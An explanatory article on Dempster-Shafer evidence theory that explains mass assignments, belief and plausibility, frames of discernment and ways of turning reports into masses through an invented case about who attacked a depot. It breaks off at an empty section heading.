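# Representing and combining uncertain intelligence reports with Dempster-Shafer mass assignments

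## What a mass assignment says that a probability does not

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called "evidence theory" or the "theory of belief functions", is a mathematical method for recording uncertain evidence and combining it from several sources. It generalises probability theory, which divides all of a person's belief among single possible answers, by letting part of the belief rest on a group of answers without dividing it among them. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists medicine, defence, finance and climate change among the theory's fields of application. One of its teaching examples is an intelligence problem in which an ally's message narrows the possible targets of a coming attack from five to two, but the link that carried the message may have been out of order.

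In an invented case with the same structure, someone attacked a depot, and the analyst is sure that the attacker was group A, group B or group C, acting alone. The analyst receives three reports.

| Report | Content | Belief on that content | Belief left on "A, B or C" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "A or B" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | "B" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | "C" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Report 1 might come from a guard who recognised a type of truck that A and B both drive and C does not. The guard could be mistaken, so the analyst puts 0.7 on the report instead of 1. But nothing the guard saw distinguishes A from B.

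### The choice that a single distribution forces

To enter report 1 as an ordinary probability distribution, the analyst needs three numbers, P(A), P(B) and P(C), which sum to 1. The report contains none of them. Splitting the 0.7 evenly between A and B gives each 0.35, but 0.6 and 0.1 would fit the guard's story just as well. The other 0.3 represents doubt about the guard. If the analyst assigns it all to C, the distribution is 0.35, 0.35, 0.30, and doubt about the guard becomes support for a group the guard never mentioned. If the analyst spreads it evenly over all three groups, the distribution is 0.45, 0.45, 0.10.

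Suppose the analyst later learns for certain that A's fighters were all elsewhere that night. Ruling out A and rescaling raises the probability of B to 0.35/0.65, about 0.54, in one version and to 0.45/0.55, about 0.82, in the other. The whole difference comes from the analyst's own choices. If the 0.7 had stayed on the pair "A or B", all of it would now move to B, and the remaining 0.3 would be on "B or C".

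A Bayesian, who expresses all belief as probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives, would object that neither split is a sensible model of a witness. The Bayesian would start with prior probabilities for the three groups and ask how likely the guard's report would be if each were guilty. The objection is fair, and this method is a good one where good priors exist. But the priors have to come from outside report 1, so an analyst who has none must invent them before using the report.

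Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, gives the example of a car's sensor that classifies an object as "pedestrian or vehicle" and has a 10% chance of malfunctioning. He warns students that assigning a mass of 0.90 to the pair is not the same as assigning 0.45 to each member.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The **frame of discernment**, Θ, is the list of possible answers to the question, exactly one of which is correct. For the depot, Θ = {A, B, C}. Each subset of the frame stands for a proposition, so {A, B} means that the attacker was A or B, and Θ means that it was one of the three. The empty set ∅ means "none of them", which is impossible if the list is complete.

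A **basic probability assignment**, or mass assignment, is a function m that gives each subset X of the frame a number from 0 to 1, such that

m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(X) = 1, summing over all subsets X of Θ.

The number m(X) is the **mass** on X: the portion of belief that the analyst commits to X and to nothing more specific. A subset with mass above zero is a **focal element**. Report 1 has two of them:

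m({A, B}) = 0.7 and m(Θ) = 0.3.

Every other subset has mass zero. The value m({A}) = 0 means only that no part of the evidence singles A out, not that A is an unlikely culprit.

To see how a proposition stands overall, the analyst adds up masses in two ways. The **belief** in X is the total mass on subsets that imply X, meaning the non-empty subsets that lie wholly inside it:

Bel(X) = Σ m(Y), summing over all non-empty Y with Y ⊆ X.

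The **plausibility** of X is the total mass on subsets that are compatible with X, meaning those that share at least one answer with it:

Pl(X) = Σ m(Y), summing over all Y with Y ∩ X ≠ ∅.

For report 1 alone, the sums come out as follows.

| Subset | m | Bel | Pl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {C} | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| {A, B} | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
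| {A, C} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Θ | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The pair {A, B} has belief 0.7 because only the 0.7 lies inside it. Its plausibility is 1 because both focal elements overlap it, so nothing in the report counts against "A or B". Group C has belief 0 and plausibility 0.3. No evidence points to C, but C could still have done it if the guard was wrong about the truck, and the analyst left 0.3 on Θ to allow for that. Groups A and B each have belief 0 and plausibility 1, the widest possible gap. Either may be guilty, and the report gives no reason to favor one over the other.

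The plausibility of a proposition is also 1 minus the belief in its negation, Pl(X) = 1 − Bel(not X). So Pl({C}) = 1 − Bel({A, B}) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, as in the table.

In Shafer's theory, Bel measures how far the evidence supports a proposition. Shafer (1976), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, the book that gave the theory its present form, expressly drops the reading of 0.7 and 1 as limits on some true but unknown probability of "A or B". Other writers have built a theory on that reading, called imprecise probabilities, but Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, insists that it is a different theory.

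When two propositions are mutually exclusive, the belief that one or the other is true is at least the sum of the separate beliefs and can exceed it, whereas the probability always equals the sum of the separate probabilities. For example, if a report assigns a mass of 0.7 to {A, B} and none to {A} or {B}, then Bel({A, B}) = 0.7 but Bel({A}) + Bel({B}) = 0, because the mass supports the pair without supporting either member.

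The masses can also be worked out backwards from the beliefs, by the formula

m(X) = Σ (−1)^(|X|−|Y|) Bel(Y), summing over all Y ⊆ X,

where |X| is the number of answers in X. For the pair this gives Bel({A, B}) − Bel({A}) − Bel({B}) = 0.7 − 0 − 0 = 0.7. Nothing gets lost, then, in going from one function to another, and the choice is one of convenience. Liu and Yager, in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, find masses the more natural way to enter evidence, and belief and plausibility the more intuitive way to summarise its effect.

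Because mass can go on any non-empty subset, the number of masses to specify can grow quickly with the size of the frame. A frame of three answers has seven non-empty subsets, and a frame of ten has 1,023. In practice, analysts mostly use very simple assignments. All three depot reports use **simple support**, which puts mass s on one subset and 1 − s on the whole frame. If every focal element contains a single answer, Bel and Pl are equal and the assignment is an ordinary probability distribution, so an analyst who has a well-founded distribution can enter it unchanged.

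Report 2 is not a probability distribution, even though it names a single group. It assigns 0.6 to {B} and the remaining 0.4 to the whole frame, so Bel({B}) = 0.6 while the belief that it was not B is zero. A probability of 0.6 for B would imply a probability of 0.4 against B.

### No belief either way

Before any report comes in, the analyst knows only that the attacker was A, B or C. The **vacuous assignment** represents this state by putting all the mass on the whole frame, so m(Θ) = 1. Every proposition except Θ then has belief 0, and every proposition except the impossible one has plausibility 1. The analyst therefore has belief 0 both that A did it and that A did not.

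No probability distribution can express complete ignorance. *Statistical evidence and belief functions*, a discussion of Shafer's proposals, gives the example of a coin about which one knows nothing. If the probability of heads measures the strength of one's belief in heads, then zero cannot stand for ignorance, because it means complete confidence that the coin will not land heads. The usual Bayesian reply is the principle of insufficient reason (or of indifference), which goes back to Laplace and assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one to another.

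For the depot, that means one third each for A, B and C, so the probability that A is innocent is two thirds. An analyst with no evidence would be twice as confident of A's innocence as of A's guilt, and likewise for B and C. Liu and Yager object that a uniform distribution mixes lack of belief with disbelief. A person who has never seen a coin ends up giving heads the same 50% that a person who has tested the coin and found it fair should give.

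The figure also depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) illustrates this with the question of whether there is life around the star Sirius. With two possibilities, life or no life, the uniform distribution gives life a probability of 1/2. Splitting "no life" into "planets but no life" and "no planets" lowers that probability to 1/3, though nobody has learned anything about Sirius. Similarly, in the depot case, if the analyst lists C's northern and southern wings separately, a uniform distribution over the four entries lowers the probability of A from 1/3 to 1/4 and raises that of C as a whole from 1/3 to 1/2. Under the vacuous assignment, A and C keep belief 0 and plausibility 1 on either list.

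Denœux points out that continuous quantities give the same problem, because if a quantity is uniform over a range, its reciprocal is not. Suppose a convoy covered 60 kilometres at between 20 and 60 kilometres an hour. Spreading probability evenly over the speeds gives a one-half chance that it went faster than 40. The journey took between one and three hours, and spreading probability evenly over the times instead makes that chance one quarter.

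A uniform prior is the right choice when the possibilities really are symmetric, as with a well-made die, but it causes trouble when it is used to represent having no information. Fine (1977), reviewing *A mathematical theory of evidence*, thought Shafer's representation of ignorance was better than anything in ordinary probability theory. He was more critical of the rest of the book, which in his view did not explain how to get from a body of evidence to the numbers.

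Partial ignorance is more common than total ignorance, and Shafer (1981) gives an example in *Two Theories of Probability*. An elderly neighbour told him, with some hesitation, that his house in Kansas had once been the office of a small quarry. Shafer had only limited trust in the man's memory, but he had no evidence against the story. He assigned 0.2 of his belief to the story and none to its denial, and left the other 0.8 uncommitted. A Bayesian who gave the story a probability of 0.2 would have to give its denial a probability of 0.8, even with no evidence against the story.

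### Where the theory came from

Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, printed anonymously in the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1699, considered two reporters who each give five sixths of certainty. If they independently attest the same event, the first leaves one sixth of certainty missing and the second supplies five sixths of that, so together they give 35/36. If the second only passes on what the first told him, the certainty falls to 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, dates the method to the 1680s and treats it as the simplest case of combining belief functions. Each of Hooper's reporters supports the event to some degree and leaves the rest of the belief uncommitted, as in a simple support assignment.

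Jacob Bernoulli, whose *Ars Conjectandi* appeared in 1713, saw that some evidence can support a proposition but never count against it. In an example that Liu and Yager retell, someone stabs a man in a crowd, and a suspect named Gracchus turns pale under questioning. The pallor proves his guilt if a guilty conscience caused it, but if cold or melancholy caused it, it proves neither guilt nor innocence. Bernoulli was willing to let the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to less than 1. According to Fine, later efforts along this line were sporadic and gained little momentum.

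The modern theory began in the 1960s with the Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster, who was trying to make sense of R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" method for deriving probabilities for an unknown quantity from data without assuming a prior. His *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) starts from a source whose states have known probabilities, where each state may be compatible with several values of the quantity. Pichon's doubtful communication link is such a source. With probability 0.9 the link works and the target is one of two, and with probability 0.1 it is broken and the target could be any of the five. The lower probability of a proposition is the total probability of the states that guarantee it, and the upper probability is the total for the states that allow it. Dempster also gave a rule for combining independent sources.

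Glenn Shafer took Dempster's course in the spring of 1971, and in his 1976 book he turned Dempster's statistical framework into a general theory of evidence. He renamed the lower probabilities degrees of belief and placed masses directly on subsets of the frame, without having to describe a random source behind them. In his *Foreword* to a later collection of papers, Shafer judged that his most influential contributions had been simplifications.

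Few people outside statistics and philosophy noticed the theory until August 1981, when three papers at an artificial intelligence conference in Vancouver proposed that computers use it to reason under uncertainty. Barnett, in *Computational Methods for A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, coined the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" and showed how to cut the computing time from exponential to linear when each piece of evidence confirms or denies a single proposition. Garvey, Lowrance and Fischler (1981), in *An Inference Technique for Integrating Knowledge from Disparate Sources*, applied a derivative of the theory to machine perception. John Lowrance had brought Shafer's book to the attention of all three groups while touring California laboratories in search of a job. He later developed a system for structured argument in which analysts enter their judgements on a graded scale and the software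 combines them with Dempster's rule. According to Shafer, federal intelligence agencies eventually deployed the system widely.

### From reports to a judgement

Shafer's advice in *Two Theories of Probability* is to break the evidence into simple items, judge each one as if the others did not exist, and only then combine the judgements. He did this with five items of evidence about which part of his house was the oldest. For an analyst with a folder of reports, the work runs in this order:

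1. List the possible answers to the question; this is the frame.
2. Take each report separately, decide which subsets it supports, and give them masses.
3. Where a source may be unreliable, move part of its mass to the whole frame.
4. Check that the reports are distinct, so that the same mistake does not count twice.
5. Combine them, normally with Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses and gives each product to the answers that the reports have in common.
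6. Measure how far the reports contradict one another and, if the conflict is large, look for the cause before relying on the result.
7. Read off belief and plausibility, and convert them to a probability if the decision calls for one.

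## Setting up the frame of discernment

The frame must be defined first because mass can only be assigned to its subsets. Denœux (2021) points out in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* that any frame rests on the assumptions that only one answer is correct and that the frame is certain to contain it.

### One question, one correct answer

The analyst can list just A, B and C as answers to "Who attacked the depot?" because she is sure that the attacker acted alone. In a joint raid by A and B, both names would be correct. If joint raids were possible, the list would need seven answers: A alone, B alone, C alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. The notation {A, B} is easy to misread because it means "A or B", not "A together with B". On the seven-answer list, a sighting of B's fighters supports the four answers in which B took part, and it no longer counts against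 A.

Answers can also overlap because the list mixes two questions. In *Constructing and Reasoning about Alternative Frames of Discernment*, a paper from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Schubert considers reports about a car. "Red" and "Fast" cannot be separate answers on the list, because a car can be both, but the pair (Red, Fast) can be a single answer. His procedure builds the frame from the reports by collecting the answers they mention, trying every way of grouping them, and rejecting any grouping that splits the colours between two groups or mixes colours with speeds. Of the five groupings his three reports allow, only one survives, and it pairs each of four colours with each of two speeds. Schubert notes that statistics cannot establish that a car can be both red and fast, so a person still has to sort the answers by kind.

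Completeness is harder to check. The numbers from zero up include every possible temperature in kelvins, but a list of armed groups, like a list of accident scenarios, may be missing some. Denœux observes that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw the scenario.

### How fine the list must be

A list of possibilities can be complete and still be too coarse for the evidence. In Shafer's example of a burglary, some evidence suggests an inside job, so the frame has to separate insiders from outsiders. Other evidence suggests that the burglar was tall, so the frame has to include height. Shafer argues that if an insider might have had a stool, the frame must also include whether an insider had one.

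Suppose the evidence of height is that the burglar emptied a very high shelf. The analyst puts 0.8 on "insider" and 0.9 on "tall", and multiplying the two gives 0.72 for "tall insider". But an insider could have stood on the stool, so stronger evidence for an inside job makes the shelf weaker evidence of height. Multiplying the two numbers doesn't account for this.

With the stool in the frame there are eight possible answers (insider or outsider, tall or short, stool or no stool), and the evidence from the shelf supports "tall, or had a stool". The 0.72 now goes to "an insider who was tall or had a stool", and the belief in "tall" is zero. If the analyst also knows that no outsider could have found a stool, the shelf would become evidence of height if the burglar were proved to be an outsider, but not if the burglar were proved to be an insider.

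The depot frame could fail in the same way. If C might have stolen one of the trucks that A and B drive, no subset of {A, B, C} can express that possibility. The analyst would have to split C into "C in a stolen truck" and "C in its own vehicles". The guard's sighting would then support "A, B, or C in a stolen truck".

Any answer can be split further, so the level of detail is partly a convention. It is reasonable to stop splitting when doubts about one report no longer bear on doubts about another.

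### Moving masses between coarse and fine lists

A frame Ω is a **refinement** of a frame Θ, and Θ is a **coarsening** of Ω, if splitting some or all of the answers in Θ produces Ω. Formally, a function ρ gives each answer in Θ its own non-empty set of answers in Ω. These sets do not overlap, and together they make up Ω. For a subset X of Θ,

ρ(X) = the union of ρ({x}) over all x in X.

Each mass moves to the finer frame whole:

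m_Ω(ρ(X)) = m_Θ(X).

If the analyst splits C into its northern and southern wings, the masses from report 3 become 0.5 on {C-north, C-south} and 0.5 on the new frame of four answers. Textbooks call this the "vacuous extension" because it adds no information.

Moving from a finer frame to a coarser one usually loses information. Pichon's attack example has five possible targets, two cities and three bases. He converts the masses on these targets for an analyst who can only tell a base from a city. Each mass moves to the set of all coarse answers that its subset overlaps. The last column shows the result of converting the masses back to the five targets.

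| Mass | On the five targets | On "city" and "base" | Back on the five targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | city 2 | city | city 1 or 2 |
| 0.3 | city 2 or base 2 | city or base | any of the five |
| 0.3 | base 1 or 3 | base | base 1, 2 or 3 |

The alternative is to keep only the coarse answers that a subset covers completely. Denœux tries this in *Introduction to belief functions* (2023) on a road scene with the same structure, and all three subsets become empty. It is therefore better to combine reports on the fine list and simplify afterwards.

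Sources can use different lists as long as the lists have a common refinement. Such frames are called "compatible". In another of Pichon's examples, one analyst puts 0.5 on "the target is a base" and another puts 0.4 on "the target is on the coast". On the list of five targets, the first statement means base 1, 2 or 3, and the second means city 2 or base 3. Only base 3 fits both, so it receives the product of the two masses, 0.2, even though neither analyst could have singled it out using their own list.

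### Product frames and pruning

When a problem involves two questions, the analyst can build a **product frame**, which pairs every answer to one with every answer to the other. For identifying military targets, *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (Defence Science and Technology Group, Australia, 2015) pairs three allegiances with five platform types, which gives 15 combinations. The analyst can remove any combinations they know for certain do not occur, which leaves eight in this example.

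| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | kept | – | kept | kept | – |
| Hostile | – | kept | kept | – | – |
| Neutral | kept | – | kept | – | kept |

This frame can represent a report from a sensor that detects only allegiance. One sensor in the example assigns 0.6 to "friendly", and that mass goes to the set of three friendly pairs.

Pruning cuts the number of non-empty subsets from 32,767 to 255, so combining reports takes much less computation. But it risks building conclusions into the frame that no sensor has supplied. Type 2 remains only as a hostile platform, so a sensor that recognises type 2 but cannot determine allegiance will put its mass on "hostile, type 2". If a friendly navy has bought some type 2 ships since someone drew up the list, the system will identify them as hostile, and no later evidence can restore the missing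 pair, "friendly, type 2".

The Defence Science and Technology Group itself suggests that keeping all 15 pairs may be preferable, in case later evidence could break a deadlock. The analyst can also keep the 15 and treat the pruning as another piece of evidence, assigning a mass of, say, 0.95 to the set of eight and 0.05 to the whole frame. If a reading then gives "type 2" with certainty, "hostile" has a belief of 0.95 and "friendly" a plausibility of 0.05. This gives up the saving in computation but allows a mistake in the pruning to be corrected.

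Product frames can also represent a report that links two questions. In Pichon's example, the rule "if the enemy attacks at dawn, the target is a base" is reliable with probability 0.7. There are four possible combinations (dawn or not, base or not), and the rule excludes only a dawn attack on something other than a base. The set of the other three therefore gets a mass of 0.7, and the whole frame gets 0.3. If separate evidence assigns a mass of 0.3 to a dawn attack, the combined belief that the target is a base is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

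### When the true answer may be missing

In a **closed world** the true answer is in the frame, so ruling out A and B proves that C attacked the depot. In an **open world** the frame may omit the true answer, so ruling out A and B shows only that the attacker was C or somebody not in the frame.

The closed-world assumption is true if a sensor's library contains every platform type that could appear. People also make this assumption when they know the library has gaps, and then the evidence can only favour types in the library. The Defence Science and Technology Group warns that a friendly unit may be misidentified as hostile as a result, and its own side may fire on it.

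Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, calls adding a catch-all answer such as "other" an "easy but illusory solution" to an incomplete list of answers. He is concerned with surprises like the 2008 financial crisis, which people had not conceived of before it happened. An investigator can assign awkward clues to "other" when they ought to prompt a search for a new explanation. Fioretti prefers Philippe Smets's version of Dempster-Shafer theory, which leaves the mass from contradictory reports on the empty set as a sign that the list may be incomplete.

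This objection seems too strong for the depot example. "Some other group" is a clear answer, and adding it does make the list complete. But the analyst must then decide whether each report counts against "other", which the sources probably never considered. Schubert enlarges a frame by adding an element of unstated meaning to every subset, and he shows that doing so throughout removes all conflict. For the depot, report 2 would become "B or other" and report 3 "C or other". They share only "other", so the analyst would end up with a belief of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in a group that neither source mentioned.

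### A fourth group at the depot

If the analyst learns that a fourth group, D, could also have carried out the attack, the frame becomes {A, B, C, D}, and the analyst has to reread the wording of each report.

| Wording | Subset of {A, B, C} | Subset of {A, B, C, D} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A or B" | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| "not C" | {A, B} | {A, B, D} |
| "B" | {B} | {B} |
| "neither A nor C" | {B} | {B, D} |
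| no information | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C, D} |

On the old frame, "A or B" and "not C" are the same subset, but adding D separates them, so it now matters which one the guard meant. If the 0.7 is on {A, B}, the belief in "A or B" stays at 0.7 and the plausibility of D is 0.3. If it is on {A, B, D}, the belief in "A or B" drops to zero and the plausibility of D is 1. The guard recognised a type of truck, so the analyst should find out whether D also drives that type.

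Sometimes the file holds only the masses, and nobody remembers how the reports were worded. For this case Pichon describes a cautious method, the "ballooning extension", which adds the new answer to every subset that has mass. In his example, when a third city turns out to be a possible target, the 0.6 on "city 1 or base 3" moves to "city 1, base 3 or city 3". The result is the least committed assignment that would give back the old masses if the analyst later ruled out the new answer. Applied to report 1, the method produces the "not C" reading. But if the analyst also applies it to reports 2 and 3, the only answer they share is D, which gets the same unsupported 0.3 that "other" got above. It is much better to keep each report's wording next to its masses.

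### Sources that work from different lists

Methods for combining evidence usually assume that every source uses the same frame. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) still makes this assumption. He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *FNBT*, study what happens when the frames differ. In their example, one company has trained a program to distinguish setosa irises from versicolor, and another company has trained one to distinguish versicolor from virginica. A user wants to classify a flower that could be any of the three.

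If each program gives zero mass to the species missing from its own list, Dempster's rule can only return versicolor, the one species on both lists. He and colleagues prove that no further evidence can bring back an answer the rule has excluded in this way. They propose reading each mass as evidence against the other species on that program's list. Mass that the first program puts on setosa then means "not versicolor", which on the joint list of three species is "setosa or virginica".

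They tested this on three small datasets with three classes each, splitting the training data so that the two halves shared only one class. Their method classified 93.33% of the irises correctly, against 33.33% for Dempster's rule, which assigned every flower to the shared species. The best of the other methods reached 66.67%. On the wine data, their method scored 86.11% and Dempster's rule 38.89%. The gap is partly due to the choice of comparison methods, none of which extended the lists before combining.

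For the irises, the rereading gives exactly the same masses as the ballooning extension. The two methods differ in how they decide that an answer is missing from a source's list. Pichon's method adds answers that were not in the old frame. The method of He and colleagues also treats an answer as missing if the sources conflict strongly enough and the source put no mass on any subset containing it. A witness who considered C and firmly ruled it out is then treated like one who had never heard of C. That may be acceptable for a program whose training data nobody can inspect, but an analyst who can ask the witness should do so, and extend the list only if C was absent from it.

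## Turning one report into a mass assignment

The analyst in the depot case put 0.7 of their belief on the guard's "A or B". They need to know what such a number measures to choose one or to argue about it with a colleague.

### The witness and the coded message

Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* explains mass by comparing it to a simple case where the number has a clear source. He imagines that a woman named Betty tells him a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so he believes to degree 0.9 that a tree fell on the car. The other 0.1 is the chance that Betty is unreliable, in which case her report gives him no information about whether a tree fell. The 0.1 therefore stays on the whole frame, and his belief that no tree fell is zero.

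The 90% is the proportion of witnesses who are reliable. It doesn't measure how often trees fall on cars, and none of the earlier witnesses had mentioned a tree. This is useful to an analyst, who will rarely have seen the same event reported before but may have long experience of similar sources. A mass of 0.7 on the guard's report means that it deserves as much trust as the word of a witness picked at random from a group in which 70% are reliable. Shafer would judge a handshake, a well-kept ledger or a vivid memory in the same way.

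Some reports could mean several things, and for these Shafer uses the example of a **randomly coded message**. Betty knows the right answer and chooses a true statement about it. Sally draws a code at random and sends the statement in that code. The receiver knows the possible codes and their probabilities, but not which one Sally drew, so he decodes the message with each of them in turn. If code i has probability pᵢ and turns the message into "the answer is in Xᵢ", he puts mass pᵢ on Xᵢ. His belief in a proposition is the total probability of the codes under which the message implies it:

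Bel(X) = Σ pᵢ, summing over all i with Xᵢ ⊆ X.

Suppose the analyst in the depot case has an intercepted call in which someone says "the cousins did it". The analyst thinks there is a 0.5 chance that "the cousins" means B, a 0.3 chance that the speaker uses the phrase for either A or B, and a 0.2 chance that the call was about something else. The masses are 0.5 on {B}, 0.3 on {A, B} and 0.2 on Θ, so the belief in "A or B" is 0.8. If the analyst then learns that nobody uses the phrase for B alone, he or she discards the first reading and rescales the other two masses to 0.6 and 0.4.

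The comparison works only if Betty does not choose her statement in a systematically misleading way. If she knew which code Sally had drawn, she could pick a true statement that most of the other codes would turn into a false one. Similarly, an enemy who stages a phone call for the analyst to overhear can guess how the analyst will read it, so the analyst can't rely on the frequencies from honest calls.

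### Why the number is not a lower bound

Bel({A, B}) = 0.7 can mathematically be read as "the probability of A or B is at least 0.7", because for any belief function there is a set of probability distributions whose lowest value for each proposition equals the belief in it. *Tactical Evidential Reasoning* (Cleckner, 1985), a US Army captain's thesis on battlefield intelligence, uses this reading when it explains a belief of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.85 as a probability between the two.

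Shafer objects that these probabilities don't correspond to anything in the evidence. In Betty's case, they would have to measure how often a tree really had fallen when someone like her said so. He could imagine a long series of such announcements, but his actual evidence is about how reliable witnesses are on all sorts of subjects.

The two readings can also give different answers when new information arrives. In the earlier case, A's fighters turned out to have been elsewhere that night, and the whole 0.7 moved to B. That is right if 0.7 is the chance that the guard is reliable and A's absence doesn't change that chance. If 0.7 is a lower bound on the probability of "A or B", the analyst has to consider every distribution that satisfies it. One of them gives A 0.7, B zero and C 0.3. Ruling out A in that distribution makes C certain, so the lower bound for B is zero.

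Both calculations are done correctly. They differ because the first assumes that the guard's reliability doesn't depend on who attacked the depot. If the guard recognises A's trucks more easily than B's, that assumption is wrong, and 0.7 is too high for B.

The statistician Peter Walley developed another reading, in which a belief is the highest price a person would pay for a ticket that is worth 1 if the proposition is true. Someone might pay 0.7 for a ticket on "A or B" and nothing for one on "C". Shafer considers this an incomplete standard for judging evidence because it doesn't explain why the person would pay those prices. The reading also has no rule for combining evidence. Walley recommends applying Bayesian conditioning to the distributions, the method that gave B a lower bound of zero.

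The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised the more basic objection that people want the probability that a proposition is true given the evidence, whereas a belief function gives the probability that the evidence implies it. Shafer replied that sometimes there is no convincing way to construct the first probability. Shafer and Tversky, in *Weighing Evidence*, treat Bayesian probability and belief functions as two languages, each with its own meaning for the numbers. Philosophers continue to debate the issue. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, argues that belief functions model how belief should follow evidence better than sets of probabilities do.

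### From the wording to the masses

The analyst first finds the most specific subset of the frame that the report supports. They then estimate how reliable a witness would have to be to deserve the same trust as the report, assign that reliability as mass to the subset, and leave the remaining mass on the whole frame. The table shows the result for four kinds of report.

| Report | Masses | Bel({B}) | Pl({A}) | Pl({C}) |
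| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "B", beyond any doubt | {B}: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "A or B" | {A, B}: 0.7, Θ: 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "Not C" | {A, B}: 0.8, Θ: 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| "Probably B, certainly not C" | {B}: 0.6, {A, B}: 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first report is **categorical**, meaning that all its mass is on one subset. Hardly any real report justifies this. Shafer measures the weight of evidence behind a simple support of s as −log(1 − s), so that the weights of two independent reports for the same proposition add up. With natural logarithms, a mass of 0.9 has a weight of 2.3 and a mass of 0.99 has a weight of 4.6. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore takes as much evidence as reaching 0.9, and a mass of 1 would take an infinite amount.

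The second report, the guard's, has the same numbers as an example in *Estimation of the qualification and behavior of a contributor* (2023), in which a volunteer identifies a bird as "crow or raven". That answer is imprecise because it names two species, and uncertain because the bird might be neither. The size of the subset represents the imprecision, and the mass left on the frame represents the uncertainty.

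The third might come from an informant who saw C's fighters in their camp all night. Its mass goes on {A, B} only because the frame has no fourth group.

The fourth contains two claims of different strength. "Certainly not C" confines all the mass to {A, B}, and "probably B" moves 0.6 of it to {B}. The other 0.4 stays on {A, B}, because doubt about B is not evidence for A. But the source may have meant that A carries out four in ten raids of this kind, in which case the 0.4 would belong on {A}, so it is worth asking the source which it meant. The source may also be wrong to say "certainly", and the analyst allows for that by discounting.

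A source may give a broader answer when asked again. *Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values* (2022) describes two campaigns in which volunteers could do this and proposes giving each answer a share of the mass, with the shares summing to 1. Suppose a witness first says "B" with certainty 0.6, then "A or B" with certainty 0.9. With equal shares of 0.5, the masses are 0.3 on {B}, 0.45 on {A, B} and the remaining 0.25 on Θ. Treating the answers as two independent reports would be wrong, since both come from the same memory.

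An analyst should generally commit no more belief than the evidence warrants. When several assignments fit what a source said, the analyst should choose the least committed one, which leaves every proposition at least as plausible as the others do. If a source is "at least 0.7 sure that it was A or B", a mass of 0.7 on {B} would fit the statement, as would 0.7 on {A, B}, but the mass on {B} would lower the plausibility of A from 1 to 0.3 without any evidence against A.

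*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) describes mass as movable: new information can shift it from a set to smaller subsets of that set. Dempster's rule never moves it the other way. A later report can therefore correct an assignment that commits too little, but correcting one that commits too much usually means changing the original entry. This doesn't justify leaving all the mass on Θ, though. If the guard could tell A's trucks from B's, the analyst should use that.

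### Masses from likelihoods

An analyst can sometimes derive the masses from statistics. The likelihood of an answer is the probability of the observed evidence if that answer is true. Suppose the depot's attackers opened with mortar fire, which A uses in 40% of its raids, B in 80% and C in 20%. In his 1976 book, Shafer proposed making the plausibility of each answer proportional to its likelihood, with the answer that has the highest likelihood set at 1. That gives B a plausibility of 1, A 0.5 and C 0.25. Under this method, the plausibility of a set of answers equals that of its most plausible member.

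These plausibilities determine the masses. Sort the answers from the highest likelihood L₁ to the lowest Lₙ, and set Lₙ₊₁ = 0. The set of the first i answers then receives

m({x₁, …, xᵢ}) = (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₊₁) / L₁.

| Subset | Calculation | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {B} | (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 | 0.5 |
| {A, B} | (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 | 0.25 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.25 |

Each subset contains the one before it. Such an assignment is called **consonant**, and no part of it supports A or C against B.

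*Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) quotes Shafer's description of this method's assumptions as "conventions for establishing degrees of support". He did not claim to have derived the method from anything deeper. It gives an awkward result when two independent observations point in opposite directions. Suppose C is already ruled out, the first observation is twice as likely under B as under A, and the second is twice as likely under A as under B. Together, the observations are equally likely under A and B, so treating them as one observation puts all the mass on {A, B}. But if the analyst converts each observation separately and combines the results with Dempster's rule, {A}, {B} and {A, B} get one third each, so the answer depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. Shafer later suggested that the method might be all that scanty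 evidence deserves.

*Experiments Using Belief Functions and Weights of Evidence* (2013) applies the same construction to diagnosis, using how often each outcome occurs among cases with a given symptom. Unlike likelihoods, these frequencies already reflect how common each outcome is, so the equivalent for the depot would favour whichever group carries out the most raids. In tests against known diagnoses, *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* found that one of its own algorithms did better than Shafer's method. Statistical data were also generally a better guide to the relevant symptoms than expert opinion, although one way of combining the two improved the results.

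### Masses from a source's past errors

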